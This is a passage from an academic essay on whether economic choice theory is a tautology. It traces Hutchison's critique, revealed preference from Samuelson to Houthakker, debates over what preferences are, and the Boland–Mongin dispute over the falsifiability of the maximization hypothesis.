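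The label "ultra-empiricist" still stuck to Hutchison. Hart (2009), in *Machlup's misrepresentation of Hutchison's methodology*, argues that Machlup never produced evidence for it. Hart finds in the 1938 book a moderate empiricism that drew on logical positivism (the doctrine, associated with the Vienna Circle, that a meaningful statement is either true by logic or can be checked by observation). Hart thinks the label trivialized Hutchison's position and distracted readers from his main purpose, a sustained criticism of the deductive method in economics. Hart seems to be right that Hutchison was not an extreme empiricist, since Hutchison accepted indirect tests and laws with exceptions. But Machlup had some grounds for the label. Hutchison wanted a theory's assumptions to have an empirical basis and, according to O'Brien, later admitted that he had pushed the model of the natural sciences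 too far.

### Axioms known from within

The University of Chicago economist Frank Knight had attacked the book from another side in a long, indignant review, *"What Is Truth" in Economics?* (1940). Almenar reports that Knight thought Hutchison was importing logical positivism, resented the precedence this gave to natural science, and feared that the demand for empirical proof could become a covert form of social control. Knight argued that economic conduct has a purpose, but an observer sees only what people do, which may differ from what they meant to do because they make mistakes. We know about purposes from our own experience and from talking to one another, and Knight thought economists could never replace this knowledge with measurements of behaviour.

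Hutchison replied to the review in 1941. He entirely accepted Knight's further argument that testing is a social activity, which depends on agreement among observers. Knight seems right about purposes, but his point widens the range of evidence without giving content to an empty statement. If we can find out what the café owner intended by asking her, we can test the claim that she meant to maximize her profit, but nothing she tells us could test the claim that she maximized something.

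Murray Rothbard, a follower of Mises, was bolder than Knight. He sided with Hutchison against Machlup on one point, that economists should make sure of their assumptions (*In Defense of "Extreme Apriorism"*, 1957). He argued that physicists sensibly test their conclusions, because they know nothing directly of ultimate causes but can isolate facts in a laboratory. Economists, he argued, are in the reverse position. They can't test their conclusions, because historical events have many causes that nobody can separate, but they start from something everyone knows, that human beings act, meaning that they have ends and use means to try to attain them.

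Rothbard derived from this axiom the law that everyone always tries to maximize utility. He granted that nobody could conceivably falsify the axiom but denied that this was a defect. Mises had regarded the axiom as a law of thought, but Rothbard, drawing on Aristotle and Aquinas, called it a law of reality, known by inner experience and "empirically meaningful". He therefore rejected Hutchison's description of maximization as a disguised definition. He said that utility has no concrete content because economics deals with the fact that people have ends and leaves open what those ends are.

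In Rothbard's own example, a businessman gives a good job to a worthless nephew and accepts a lower profit. Rothbard saw no problem, because the businessman has maximized his "psychic" profit, which includes the satisfaction of seeing the nephew provided for. Had he turned the nephew away, he would have maximized psychic profit by doing that. The law that people maximize psychic profit fits both decisions, so it can't help anyone predict which he will take. To predict anything about hiring, Rothbard needs the further assumption that firms pursue money, which, unlike the law, experience can contradict. He regarded this assumption as a convenience that is true often enough to be useful.

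It is also doubtful that the axiom is more than a definition. Rothbard said that we cannot conceive of human beings who exist and do not act, but a person in a coma seems to exist without acting. He could reply that the axiom concerns only people capable of purposes, but that would be similar to the chemist's remark that the substance was never a gas.

### Untestable without being a tautology

In *Methodological Prescriptions in Economics* (1959), the economist Kurt Klappholz and the philosopher Joseph Agassi, who had studied under Popper, found a gap in Hutchison's scheme. Hutchison had sorted propositions into those that could conflict with observation and those that are analytic, or true by the meanings of their words. Klappholz and Agassi pointed out that a statement can be synthetic, meaning that definitions do not settle whether it is true, and still be untestable. A law with an open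 "other things equal" clause is an example. One can say without contradiction that a rise in price leaves demand unchanged even when everything else relevant stays the same, so the law of demand isn't a tautology. But when nobody has said what else is relevant, any exception can be attributed to a change in some unspecified factor. Hutchison (1960) replied under the same title, and the two critics added a rejoinder. The economist Lawrence Boland later based a defence of the maximization hypothesis on a similar distinction.

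Their correction affects Hutchison's wording more than his argument. He had said that the open clause turns an empirical proposition into an analytical one, but it leaves the proposition vague. His practical complaint, that economists who protect a law in this way learn nothing from the exceptions, applies equally to vague and analytical laws.

### How far the charge reaches

Of the four complaints called "tautology", Hutchison's argument best establishes the first, that theory is true by definition. This holds for theorems like the one about competitive firms, and for the maximization postulate when nobody says what the person maximizes or expects. The claim that one ordering covers all the menus is not true by definition, because choices like Ben's can contradict it. That makes it a scientific claim by Hutchison's own standard.

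Hutchison shows only that theory is impossible to refute when economists don't list the "other things" assumed equal, or when they supply people's expectations after the event. He also shows, from passages he selected, that some economists wrote as if they were free to do this. Those passages are weaker evidence than a record of what economists did when a prediction failed.

Hutchison's argument hardly involves the complaint that preferences are known only from the choices they are meant to explain. He did point out a similar circularity in the use of "other things equal", but he was not writing about choice as the evidence for preference. Samuelson made that idea central to the theory in a paper of the same year.

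Hutchison came closest to discussing rescue by redescription in his example of the gas. An economist who says that Ben's medium coffee becomes a different option when a large one is also offered is like a chemist who keeps the law by saying that a substance that fails to expand is not a gas. Hutchison saw that a law always protected in this way has become a definition. But he did not show that an economist can always find a new description that works, and he gave no rule for separating evasions from discoveries. The chemist would have good reason to give the substance another name if it also differed from gases in other ways.

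## Preference defined by choice: Samuelson, Little and their critics

Paul Samuelson published *A Note on the Pure Theory of Consumer's Behaviour* in February 1938, when he was a 22-year-old graduate student at Harvard. Hutchison, whose book came out the same year, objected that the postulate of maximization has no testable consequences by itself. Samuelson had a related worry and proposed to replace the postulate with a testable condition on what people buy.

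### Demand theory without utility

The economists who introduced utility in the 1870s thought of it as an amount of pleasure. Hands (2007), in *Economics, Psychology, and the History of Consumer Choice Theory*, traces how this became a problem once scientists stopped accepting introspection as observation. By the 1930s the leading theorists, among them John Hicks and Roy Allen, had kept only the consumer's ranking of bundles of goods. They worked with indifference curves, each of which joins bundles that a consumer likes equally well. They also assumed the curves are shaped so that the more coffee people have, the less bread they will give up for another cup.

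Samuelson asked why anyone should believe that indifference curves have their assumed shape, except that it leads to plausible market demand. He argued that this reason makes the argument circular, and that many economists would not accept introspection as evidence instead. He concluded that even the most advanced theory still showed "vestigial traces of the utility concept".

Samuelson's replacement was the weak axiom, applied to budgets. Under this axiom, a shopper who buys one bundle when another would have cost no more never buys the second when the first would cost no more. Suppose Dora spends £8 at the café each month. In March coffee costs £1 and croissants £2, and she buys two coffees and three croissants. In April the prices swap, and she buys three coffees and two croissants. Each month she could have bought the other month's bundle for £7, so her purchases violate the axiom.

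The axiom also has a consequence for demand. Suppose the price of coffee rises, and Dora's budget rises by just enough that she can still buy her old bundle. If she buys a different bundle, she does so while the old one is affordable, so by the weak axiom the new bundle must have been too expensive before. At the old prices the new bundle cost more than the old one, and at the new prices it costs the same. Only the price of coffee has changed, so the new bundle must contain less coffee. In symbols, with p for the list of prices, x for the bundle, and 0 and 1 for before and after,

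(p¹ − p⁰) · (x¹ − x⁰) < 0.

This is a law of demand with the "other things equal" clause written out. Other prices stay fixed, and the budget rises by a stated amount. A poor household that buys more bread when bread becomes more expensive doesn't refute the law, because its budget hasn't been raised. If its budget were raised by the stated amount and it still bought more bread, the theory would be false. Hutchison had asked economists for clauses like this, and Samuelson derived one from a condition that doesn't mention utility.

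### Samuelson's warning about circularity

Samuelson returned to the subject in *Foundations of Economic Analysis* (1947), warning that economists explain consumers' behaviour by their preferences and then define the preferences only by the behaviour. The result can easily be circular, and he thought that in many formulations it certainly was. Often economists were asserting only that people behave as they behave, which is consistent with any conceivable behaviour.

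Samuelson argued that utility theory is not meaningless, because it places definite restrictions on how purchases can vary with prices and income, and observation could in principle refute them. For example, doubling every price along with the shopper's income must leave purchases unchanged. He complained that barely half a dozen publications had derived any valid restrictions, although one might have thought that this was the whole purpose of the theory. He said that argument could not settle whether real consumers obey the restrictions.

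Samuelson accepted the tautology charge against the slogan but rejected it against the theory. His rejection depends on the assumption, stated in passing a few pages later, that each good is clearly defined and homogeneous.

Samuelson had discussed what happens without such an assumption in the previous chapter. Some economists held that doubling all the factors of production must double output. Samuelson objected that no experiment could contradict them, because if output failed to double, they could always say that some further factor was scarce. One could also invent another factor to "explain" why doubling a sphere's radius does not double its volume. He recommended that economists count only measurable goods and services as inputs. An economist who makes Ben's café choices consistent by adding "the middle one" to the description of a cup makes a move that Samuelson rejected in production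 theory. In consumer theory, Samuelson assumed the problem away by taking the list of goods as given.

### From single purchases to chains

In *Consumption Theory in Terms of Revealed Preference* (1948), Samuelson showed how to recover a consumer's indifference curves from her purchases, without asking her which bundles she is indifferent between. Suppose she divides a budget between coffee and bread and buys bundle A. She could have afforded everything else on A's budget line, so A is revealed preferred to it. The economist moves a short way along the line to a bundle B, finds the prices at which she buys B, and moves a short way along that budget line to C. A ranks above B and B above C. Joining the steps gives a broken line of bundles that all rank below A. A similar procedure gives a line of bundles that rank above A. As the steps get shorter, the two lines converge on the indifference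 curve through A.

The Oxford economist Ian Little went further in *A Reformulation of the Theory of Consumers' Behavior* (1949). He called a curve built in this way a behaviour line and held that if a person's behaviour is consistent, it must be possible to explain it by referring only to behaviour. Preference and utility would then drop out of economics, even as names for what the consumer is doing. Little welcomed this, remarking that the maximizing individual "at last disappears" in his analysis.

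Little's claim is plausible if "explain" means "predict from a pattern". If we have seen what a consistent shopper bought at some prices, we can work out part of what she will buy at others without referring to her thoughts. The claim is much less plausible if "explain" means "give the cause of her behaviour", which is how Little's critics have usually understood him.

With more than two goods, the weak axiom turned out to be too weak. Suppose Felix has £4 a week to spend and buys as follows.

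| Week | Coffee | Bread | Milk | Felix buys | He could have bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £1 | £2 | £3 | coffee and milk (£4) | coffee and bread (£3) |
| 2 | £3 | £1 | £2 | coffee and bread (£4) | bread and milk (£3) |
| 3 | £2 | £3 | £1 | bread and milk (£4) | coffee and milk (£3) |

Each week Felix can afford only two of the three pairs, because the third costs £5. No two of his purchases conflict, so he satisfies the weak axiom. But he chose coffee and milk over coffee and bread, coffee and bread over bread and milk, and bread and milk over coffee and milk, and no ordering of the pairs is consistent with all three choices.

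Hendrik Houthakker's *Revealed Preference and the Utility Function* (1950) supplied the missing condition, now called the strong axiom. If a chain of purchases leads from one bundle to another, with each bundle revealed preferred to the next, then no chain leads back. Sakai (2022), in *Consumer Decisions and Revealed Preference*, sets out both axioms formally and confirms that the weak one doesn't guarantee a utility function. (GARP, a later relative of the strong axiom, allows for ties.) Houthakker showed that demand satisfying his axiom has all the properties that utility maximization implies. His result also dealt with a difficulty that Samuelson had admitted in a footnote to *Foundations*. Some of the theory's restrictions concerned the slopes of demand functions, but real data consist of isolated purchases, and Samuelson had failed to restate those restrictions so that a finite number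 of purchases could refute them. Felix's three purchases are enough to refute Houthakker's axiom.

### What the equivalence did to Samuelson's programme

In a 1978 book, the economist Stanley Wong argued that Samuelson had given revealed preference three different purposes. In 1938 it was a new theory that would replace utility. Wong quotes Samuelson's claim from that year that the new starting point yielded "all the elements of the previous analysis". In 1948 it was a method for constructing indifference curves from market data, and in 1950 it was a way of stating everything observable that ordinal utility theory implies. Wong objects that these purposes conflict. If the new theory has exactly the same implications as the old one, it is hard to see how it frees economics from the old one. And if indifference curves were suspect in 1938, it is strange that Samuelson offered a method for drawing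 them ten years later.

Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, records that in 1938 Samuelson dismissed the one restriction that couldn't be derived from the weak axiom, saying he couldn't see that it was an important problem, especially for anyone willing to dispense with utility. After Houthakker derived it, Samuelson wrote that he had always wanted a theory with the full implications of ordinal utility.

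Historians disagree about how much of a reversal this was. In *Not a behaviorist*, Moscati (2019) finds that Samuelson favoured the ordinal-utility approach from about mid-1938, and that the usual picture of him as a young man set on abolishing utility is therefore wrong. In *Paul Samuelson and Revealed Preference Theory*, Hands (2014) treats revealed preference as a family of distinct theories and uses Samuelson's archive to ask whether he changed his mind about their purpose.

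Wong's objection counts against Samuelson's account of what he was doing, but it does not support the tautology charge. If utility theory and the strong axiom have the same implications for demand, then utility theory rules out the same purchases as the strong axiom, including Felix's. The equivalence made the attempt to abolish utility look pointless because it showed that utility theory already had content.

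### The same bundle at every price and date

Both axioms compare purchases made at different times and prices, so applying them requires a way to tell when two purchases concern the same thing. Samuelson, Little and Houthakker all describe an option as a bundle, a list of quantities. Sakai's formal version makes this explicit by treating every bundle as a point in one fixed space, with an axis for each good but none for price or date.

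Without this assumption, Dora's purchases no longer conflict. Perhaps she enjoys a treat more when it is expensive, so that a £2 coffee and a £1 coffee are different goods to her. In that case, the bundle she bought in April was not on sale in March, so her March purchase revealed nothing about it. The same reasoning applies to Felix, and to any set of purchases in which the prices differ every time, so neither axiom rules out any such set if price is part of the description of the good.

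Many goods can reasonably be assumed to stay the same when their price changes. Petrol works the same at any price, and someone who claims that it is a different good at £1.40 a litre is probably making excuses. The assumption is less reasonable for wine, gifts and designer handbags. Either way, it is a claim about what the shopper cares about, and neither axiom implies it.

### A preference that nobody can violate

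Murray Rothbard agreed with Samuelson that choices reveal preferences. In *Toward a Reconstruction of Utility and Welfare Economics* (1956) he called his own version "demonstrated preference". If a man spends an hour at a concert when he could have gone to a film, he ranked the concert higher. Rothbard held that the act reveals only part of the man's ranking at that moment, and that if he goes to the film the next night, his ranking has changed.

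Rothbard thought that Samuelson and his followers had confused consistency, which means having a transitive ranking at a given time, with constancy, which means keeping the same ranking over time. He argued that people who change their minds are not irrational, and that no valid theory can depend on assuming that they don't. He cited the economist Charles Kennedy, a supporter of revealed preference, who had asked what respectable science would accept such an assumption "for one moment" but kept it on the grounds that utility theory would be useless otherwise.

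Rothbard was right that constancy and consistency are different, and that the tests depend on constancy. Felix made his three purchases over three weeks, and he may have stopped liking milk. But dropping constancy creates a bigger problem than Rothbard admits. A single act shows only that the person ranked the chosen option above the others available. We need to see several choices to find that someone ranks A over B, B over C and C over A, and Rothbard attributes any conflict between them to a change of ranking. He still requires consistency, but nobody could ever observe a breach of it.

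An experimenter could try to avoid this by having Felix fill in his purchases for all three sets of prices in one sitting, then drawing one set at random to be carried out, so that every choice has something at stake. Rothbard could still reply that Felix had chosen one thing, the completed form, and had demonstrated that he preferred it to any other form. Demonstrated preference cannot be refuted because its defender can always redescribe the act so that the conflict disappears.

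The assumption that preferences stay constant is a factual claim, though Kennedy defends it only as useful. A person's ranking of breakfasts surely often does stay the same for three weeks, but it could change. Rothbard's objection that the assumption is sometimes false shows that it isn't a tautology.

### Whether preference just is choice

Beck distinguishes three things that people call revealed preference theory. The first is a research programme, from Samuelson and Houthakker onwards, on deriving utility functions from choices. The second is the thesis that choices are the only evidence economists should use. The third and most contested is a thesis about what preferences are. It holds that, in economics, saying someone prefers x to y means only that she would choose x in some circumstances where y is available. Philosophers call this a behavioural reading of "preference". On the rival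 mental reading, a preference is a state of mind that helps to cause the choice.

Samuelson was relaxed about the question by the time he gave his Nobel lecture in 1970. He said there that physicists find it useful to describe a ball on a slope as rolling "as if to minimize the integral of action". Nobody concludes that the ball is trying to minimize anything. He added that much of his early work had been about why such descriptions are useful.

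If we define preference as choice, Macaulay's complaint applies fully to the slogan that people choose what they prefer, and we can test only whether their choices are consistent. But the slogan can be false if the definition covers only some choices. Suppose we define Ben's preferences by what he takes when only two cups are on offer. He then prefers small to medium and medium to large, but he takes the medium when all three are on offer, so "Ben chooses what he prefers" is false. The slogan is true by definition only if each choice defines the preference it satisfies, as it does for Rothbard.

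### Choices reveal preferences only to someone who knows the beliefs

The philosopher Daniel Hausman has pressed the best-known objection to the behavioural reading, which is that we need to know what someone believed about the options before we can infer from her choice how she ranks them. Beck illustrates it with an example from the philosopher Johanna Thoma. Sam eats a whole spoonful of wasabi, believing that it is avocado. If her choice is her preference, she prefers a spoonful of wasabi to none, and anyone who uses this to predict her next lunch will be wrong.

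Hausman's strongest premise is that economists already separate preference from choice in their own models. In game theory, each player has a ranking of outcomes and beliefs about what the others will do, and the theorist derives the choice from both. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each decide whether to cooperate or defect, and each ranks "I defect while you cooperate" highest. Neither player can choose that outcome, because it depends partly on the other's choice, so the ranking can't be a record of choices among outcomes.

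The objection also strengthens the tautology charge. If we can attribute any beliefs we like to a person, her acts are consistent with any preference ranking. Sam may have eaten the spoonful because she loves wasabi, or because she hates wasabi but loves avocado and thought that was what she was eating. Hutchison had found the same freedom in the example of the café owner, whose sales forecasts were left unstated. We also can't start by working out Sam's beliefs from her behaviour, because we would need to know her preferences to do that.

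Consumer theorists avoid the problem by assuming that shoppers know what they are buying. That is a fair assumption for petrol and bread, so Hausman's objection does little to weaken the conclusion that Felix's purchases fit no ordering. But the objection does show that two purchases can conflict because of a mistake as well as a change of taste. We can often find out which, for example by asking Sam what she thought was on the spoon.

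Some economists reject evidence from psychology and brain scans on principle. The most uncompromising defence of this position is Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer's *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2008). Their boldest premise is that a theory has no content beyond its testable implications for choice. On this view, if such evidence suggests a new model, either the model predicts different choices and can be tested against them, or it predicts the same choices and economists lose nothing by ignoring it.

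Their argument works better for testing models than for choosing between models that fit the existing data equally well. In another of Thoma's examples, a woman drinks coffee on ordinary days and tea before an important meeting. An economist who has watched her only on ordinary days will rank coffee above tea, and every observation will fit that ranking. A rival model that takes meetings into account makes different predictions only for meeting days, which nobody has yet observed. Until someone observes one, the economist can find out which model to use only by asking her, and an economist who doesn't ask will predict coffee on the morning of the meeting.

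### Thoma's defence

Thoma draws a different conclusion from the example of the coffee drinker. To fit both of the drinker's habits into one ordering, an economist has to describe the options finely, as "coffee on an ordinary day" and "tea before an important meeting". The drinker needn't have any attitude to options described like that. On an ordinary day she likes the taste of coffee and doesn't think about meetings. Thoma's strongest premise is that the preferences in economists' models are usually too fine-grained to match any attitude people form before they choose. She infers that economists should treat these preferences as patterns in choice.

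Beck answers that a mental state needn't be a conscious thought. Functionalists define a mental state as whatever plays a certain causal role, as a thermostat is whatever switches the heating on and off according to the temperature. The woman's preference could then be the whole mechanism that makes her take coffee on some days and tea on others, including parts that are idle today. This seems a good reply to the claim that there is no mental state for "preference" to name, but it gives economists no reason to investigate the mechanism when data on choices are enough.

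Thoma also tries to answer the argument from belief. She allows economists to refer to beliefs, but only to describe the options. A description must fit what the agent believes about the options, and it must include any feature the agent perceives whose presence or absence would change the agent's choice. Economists could then say nothing about the agent's motives. Beck objects that the features that change a person's choices are just the ones that person's motives respond to, and that Thoma has therefore brought in motives indirectly.

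The second condition also matters for the tautology charge. Ben can see whether large cups are available, and his choice depends on it, so the condition requires redescribing his options so that his choices fit an ordering. A rule that admits every difference to which choices respond will admit the differences responsible for a violation. Thoma's condition may be a good account of what an agent's options are, but someone who adopts it can no longer use Ben as evidence that the theory has content.

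### Explaining a choice by a preference

The remaining objection to the behavioural reading is that it leaves preferences unable to cause choices, since nothing can cause itself. If my preference for the vegetarian dish is my choosing it, then "I chose it because I preferred it" means that I chose it because I chose it.

Some defenders reply with an account of causation on which X causes Y if changing X, and nothing else, would change Y. On this account, one choice could explain another. Suppose I choose coffee over tea, and would also choose a coin-toss for coffee over a coin-toss for tea. Beck asks us to imagine changing only the first choice. If somebody jogs my hand so that I pick up the tea, I will still bet on the coffee, because whatever made me want coffee is untouched. The two choices go together because they have a common cause, which the behavioural reading leaves out.

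Leaving out the mental attitude also means giving up evidence. Beck borrows an example from the philosopher Francesco Guala, in which neither Tony nor Vince gives money for the neighbourhood Christmas fair. Tony expects that nobody else will give, and is sorry that there won't be a fair. Vince hates Christmas fairs. Although they make the same choice, Tony's regret is a reason to predict that he would contribute if he thought others would, even if he has never done so before. On the mental reading, the regret is evidence because it comes from the same attitude that governs his giving. Such evidence answers the complaint that we know people's preferences only from the choices they are supposed to explain.

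Adopting the mental reading does not by itself remove the tautology. Hausman takes a preference to be a person's overall comparison of two options, counting every consideration that matters to her. Beck points out that if the person's beliefs are true, it is then almost true by definition that she chooses what she prefers. So saying that Ana ranked the medium highest explains as little on the mental reading as on the behavioural one. Beck thinks preferences explain large sets of choices, because a utility function that fits many of them rules out most of the mechanisms that could have produced her behaviour.

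The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh reaches a similar conclusion without the mechanism in *A Unificationist Defence of Revealed Preferences* (2020). Her strongest premise is that explaining something means bringing it under a pattern that covers many other things, whether or not the pattern is a cause. On this view, Ana's ordering explains why she took the medium on Tuesday because it also covers her choices on every other day.

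If Vredenburgh is right, how much a preference explains depends on how many choices it covers, and we can count these. Ten options form 1,013 menus of two or more. If a person's choices fit an ordering, a ranked list of ten items accounts for all 1,013 choices. But if each option counts as a different one on every menu where it appears, the ranking has to place 5,110 options to account for the same choices, and a list of the choices themselves would be shorter.

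## Whether "everyone maximizes something" can be refuted

If an economist says that Ana ranks the medium first, the small second and the large third, her choices could contradict the claim. Economists also make a looser claim, that everyone maximizes something, and critics who call the theory a tautology often have this one in mind. In *On the Futility of Criticizing the Neoclassical Maximization Hypothesis* (1981), the economist Lawrence Boland agreed with the critics that nobody could refute the looser claim, but denied that it was a tautology. He argued that it can't be refuted because it combines "every" with "there is" (for every person, there is something that person maximizes).

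### Boland's argument

Boland was answering economists who thought people don't maximize, or can't. George Shackle had argued that maximizing is impossible, because choosing the best alternative takes knowledge that nobody can acquire. Herbert Simon held that people "satisfice", settling for an option that is good enough. Harvey Leibenstein thought maximizing was at best a special case.

In *The Principles of Economics*, Boland (1992) replied to Shackle that people can have true beliefs they cannot prove, and that a maximizer doesn't need true beliefs anyway. A shopper who is wrong about what she will enjoy can still pick whatever she thinks is best.

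Simon and Leibenstein posed a harder problem because they said the hypothesis was possible but false. Boland's reply starts from a contrast made famous by Karl Popper. No number of white swans proves that all swans are white, but one black swan refutes it. The claim "there is a black swan" can be proved by finding one, but no search can refute it, because the swan may be somewhere nobody has looked.

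Some statements combine the two forms. The philosopher John Watkins called them "all-and-some" statements in the 1950s, as Mongin (1986) recounts in *Are "All-and-Some" Statements Falsifiable After All?*. We can't prove "for every metal there is an acid that dissolves it", for example, because there may always be another metal to test. If a metal resists every acid we try, that doesn't refute the statement either, because an untried acid might dissolve it. Watkins made an exception for statements that limit the search, such as "There is a solvent for this metal in the next room", which is easy to check.

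Boland held that the maximization hypothesis, properly stated, is "For all decision-makers there is something they maximize". He argued that nobody can prove it, because it covers all decision-makers, or refute it, because it doesn't specify what they maximize. Suppose a critic says that Hugo, who buys the first sandwich he finds acceptable, maximizes nothing. On Boland's view, the critic could be right but couldn't show it, because that would require ruling out everything Hugo might be maximizing. Boland added that the critics' own claim, that some people do not maximize, is no more testable than the hypothesis.

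Boland's treatment of Simon shows how someone might defend the claim that everyone maximizes something. Some readers took Simon to mean that people satisfice because gathering all the relevant information would cost too much. Boland replied that such people would be minimizing cost, which is another form of maximization.

Like Klappholz and Agassi before him, Boland held that a statement can be untestable without being a tautology. We can imagine someone who maximizes nothing, so "everyone maximizes something" could be false. Boland called the hypothesis metaphysical, meaning that economists take it as given so that they can explain other things. Unlike being a tautology, being metaphysical in this sense depends on how researchers use a statement.

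He also warned that economists could make the hypothesis a real tautology by trying to protect it. If the claim that a shopper finds the best of all possible bundles seems too demanding, they may claim only that she finds the best bundle in the neighbourhood of the one she chose. But if they define that neighbourhood as the region where her utility curve has the right shape for a maximum, the hypothesis becomes circular.

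### Caldwell: maximizing "glitch"

In a 1983 reply, Bruce Caldwell, a historian of economic thought, agreed that the hypothesis was untestable but thought this was because it doesn't say what people maximize. *Consistent Choice and Falsifiability of the Maximization Hypothesis* (Dasgupta, Kumar and Pattanaik, 1999) reports his argument that the same problem would arise if we said that everyone maximizes "glitch" and nobody knew what glitch was.

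This is right about a single choice. If Hugo maximizes the money in his pocket, he will take the cheaper of two identical sandwiches, but if he maximizes glitch he might take either. Several choices, though, can refute even the claim that he maximizes glitch, provided that each kind of sandwich contains a fixed amount of it and no two kinds contain the same amount. If Hugo takes cheese over ham and ham over egg, then cheese must contain more glitch than egg, so taking egg over cheese would refute the claim. Dasgupta and colleagues make the same point in general terms by defining a maximizer as someone whose choices are rationalizable by an ordering, whatever that ordering measures.

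Caldwell's second argument is that if Hugo does take egg over cheese, his tastes may have changed, or he may have learned something about the eggs. A test of consistency therefore also tests whether his preferences and information stayed the same. Dasgupta and colleagues answer by making constancy part of the hypothesis. In their version each person has one choice function, so a change of taste that leads to inconsistent choices counts against the hypothesis like any other inconsistency. This settles the matter only for those who accept their version. Economists who want to allow people to change their minds can keep Caldwell's, but they then need independent evidence that a change took place. Otherwise, as in Rothbard's position, no conflict between choices can ever count against the hypothesis.

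### Mongin: three choices that no function fits

The French economist and philosopher Philippe Mongin attacked Boland's reasoning by producing a statement with exactly the form that Boland described and showing that observation could refute it. The statement, which he labelled (S), is "For every consumer there exists a continuous function V that represents his preferences". V is a utility function, so it gives higher numbers to bundles the consumer ranks higher and equal numbers to bundles the consumer ranks equally. (S) begins with "every" and continues with "there exists", and it covers infinitely many possible consumers and bundles, so Watkins's exception does not apply.

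Mongin gives two reasons why (S) is refutable. One relies on a theorem that (S) is equivalent to the conjunction of four axioms, which say that preferences are complete, reflexive, transitive and continuous. Logically equivalent statements should be refutable by the same observations. A conjunction is false if any part of it is false, and transitivity is an ordinary universal claim, like the one about swans, so a counterexample to transitivity would refute (S) even though no finite number of observations could contradict the continuity axiom.

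Mongin's other reason doesn't depend on the axioms. Take a consumer called Greta and three bundles, α, β and γ. She regards α as at least as good as β, but not the other way round. She also regards β as at least as good as γ, and γ as at least as good as α. If a function V represents her preferences, then

V(α) > V(β)

V(β) ≥ V(γ)

V(γ) ≥ V(α).

By the list, V(α) > V(β) ≥ V(γ) ≥ V(α), so V(α) would have to be greater than itself, which is impossible. Greta therefore has no such function, and if anyone has preferences like hers, (S) is false.

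One of the three preferences has to be strict. If Greta were indifferent throughout, a function that gave all three bundles the same number would fit. Seeing her take α over β doesn't prove that she strictly prefers it, since she might have picked at random between two she liked equally. An experimenter could charge her a penny extra for α. If she still takes it, she strictly prefers α, assuming she would rather keep a penny than lose one. The refutation needs that assumption, which seems no more doubtful than the assumptions behind most experiments.

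Boland later conceded part of this. In a note to the 1992 book, he cited Mongin and wrote that the problem is that the statement is incomplete, and that adding conditions on the function, such as transitivity, may make it refutable. Mongin doubted that there was any other sensible way to complete it. He thought that maximizing makes no sense when preferences are circular, so any reasonable version of the hypothesis would include transitivity.

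### Why "there is" does not always prevent refutation

Boland's defender asks the critic to rule out every function that Greta might be maximizing, and there are infinitely many. But the argument from the three inequalities rules them all out at once, because it uses only the fact that every such function gives each bundle one number. Nobody could rule out every acid this way, because we learn little about the next acid from finding that one leaves a metal intact.

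Simon had noticed that theories in other sciences work in the same way. For example, a theory might claim that there is some number k such that the distance a spring stretches always equals k times the weight hung on it. If one kilogram stretches the spring by 2 centimetres and two kilograms stretch it by 6, then k would have to be both 2 and 3, so these two observations rule out all of the infinitely many possible values of k.

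Simon suggested that the difference lies in what "there is" refers to. If it refers to something observable, such as a unicorn, nobody can refute the statement unless it limits where to look. If it refers to a theoretical quantity, such as k, refutation may be possible. Mongin pointed out that a theoretical quantity is not enough to guarantee this. If we reverse the order, the claim becomes that for every observation there is some k such that y equals k times x. Now k can be 2 for the first weight and 3 for the second, so the spring no longer conflicts with the claim, which is worthless even though k is as theoretical as before.

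Mongin preferred an explanation from logic. In (S), "there exists" refers to a function, not an object like an acid. Logicians call this second-order quantification. He showed how to replace "there exists" with a named function, U(c, x), for the utility that consumer c gets from bundle x. The only quantifier left is then "for every", and by a theorem from 1967 the new sentence has the same consequences for observed preferences as the old one. So (S) was an ordinary universal claim all along, and Mongin thought Watkins's view could still hold for statements about objects.

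Dasgupta and colleagues found a counterexample that doesn't involve functions. Their example is the claim that every person brought up outside a clinical environment was exposed, in the first year of life, to some air pollutant that makes everyone exposed to it at that age completely bald by 25. The claim has Boland's form, an "every" followed by a "there is", but one such person who still has hair at 30 shows that it is false. We don't have to test the pollutants one by one, because if that person had been exposed to any pollutant with the supposed effect, they would be bald.

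A follower of Watkins could object that the sentence covers only the pollutants around one baby in one year, and so limits the search in the way Watkins allowed for. The limit matters because it guarantees that the 30-year-old was exposed to every candidate, but nobody has to carry out the search to refute the sentence. The example shows that the words "there is" do not make a claim irrefutable, so Boland needed some further feature of the maximization hypothesis to reach his conclusion.

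Boylan and O'Gorman (1987), in *The Falsifiability of the Neoclassical Maximization Hypothesis*, argued that Boland was wrong to treat the hypothesis as an all-and-some statement, that Mongin was wrong to call it falsifiable when treated as one, and that Boland's defence of a metaphysical core in economics was unconvincing as philosophy of science. It is hard to see how the second point could hold for (S), which Greta's three preferences contradict. The point is easier to defend for Boland's own sentence, in which "something" could mean anything. Mongin showed that one precise version of the hypothesis could be refuted, but an economist who holds a vaguer version may not think this affects their view.

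### Naming another function

Boland took roughly this line in his later reply to Mongin, saying that his paper was about how economists use the hypothesis. When a critic shows that some function violates the axioms, a defender can always assert that another function satisfies them. This protects the hypothesis even if it is false, whether or not the axioms are falsifiable. Boland thought the real question was whether anyone could ever defeat this strategy.

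The strategy does not work against Greta as described. Let α, β and γ be a small, a medium and a large coffee. The defender cannot name another function of the three cups, because the inequalities exclude every function of the three cups. He has to name a function of something else. For instance, he can say that a small coffee is one option when the alternative is a medium and a different option when the alternative is a large. That gives six options in place of three, and the inequalities become

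V(small beside medium) > V(medium beside small)

V(medium beside large) ≥ V(large beside medium)

V(large beside small) ≥ V(small beside large).

No option appears twice, so the inequalities no longer form a chain. We can satisfy them by giving 1 to each cup Greta takes and 0 to each cup she leaves.

The defender could also keep the three cups as the options and say that Greta maximizes one function on Monday and another on Tuesday. This is like replacing a single k for the spring with a new k for every weight. It is also equivalent to redefining each option as a cup on a particular day, since a separate function for each day gives the same numbers as one function of cup and day.

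"There is something Greta maximizes" has the same logical form whether the "something" is a function of the cup alone or of the cup and its neighbours, but three choices can refute it only in the first case. The protection from refutation that Boland described must therefore come from the freedom to redescribe what she chooses. Dasgupta and colleagues similarly conclude that the hypothesis is untestable because an observer cannot know which features of an option matter to the chooser.

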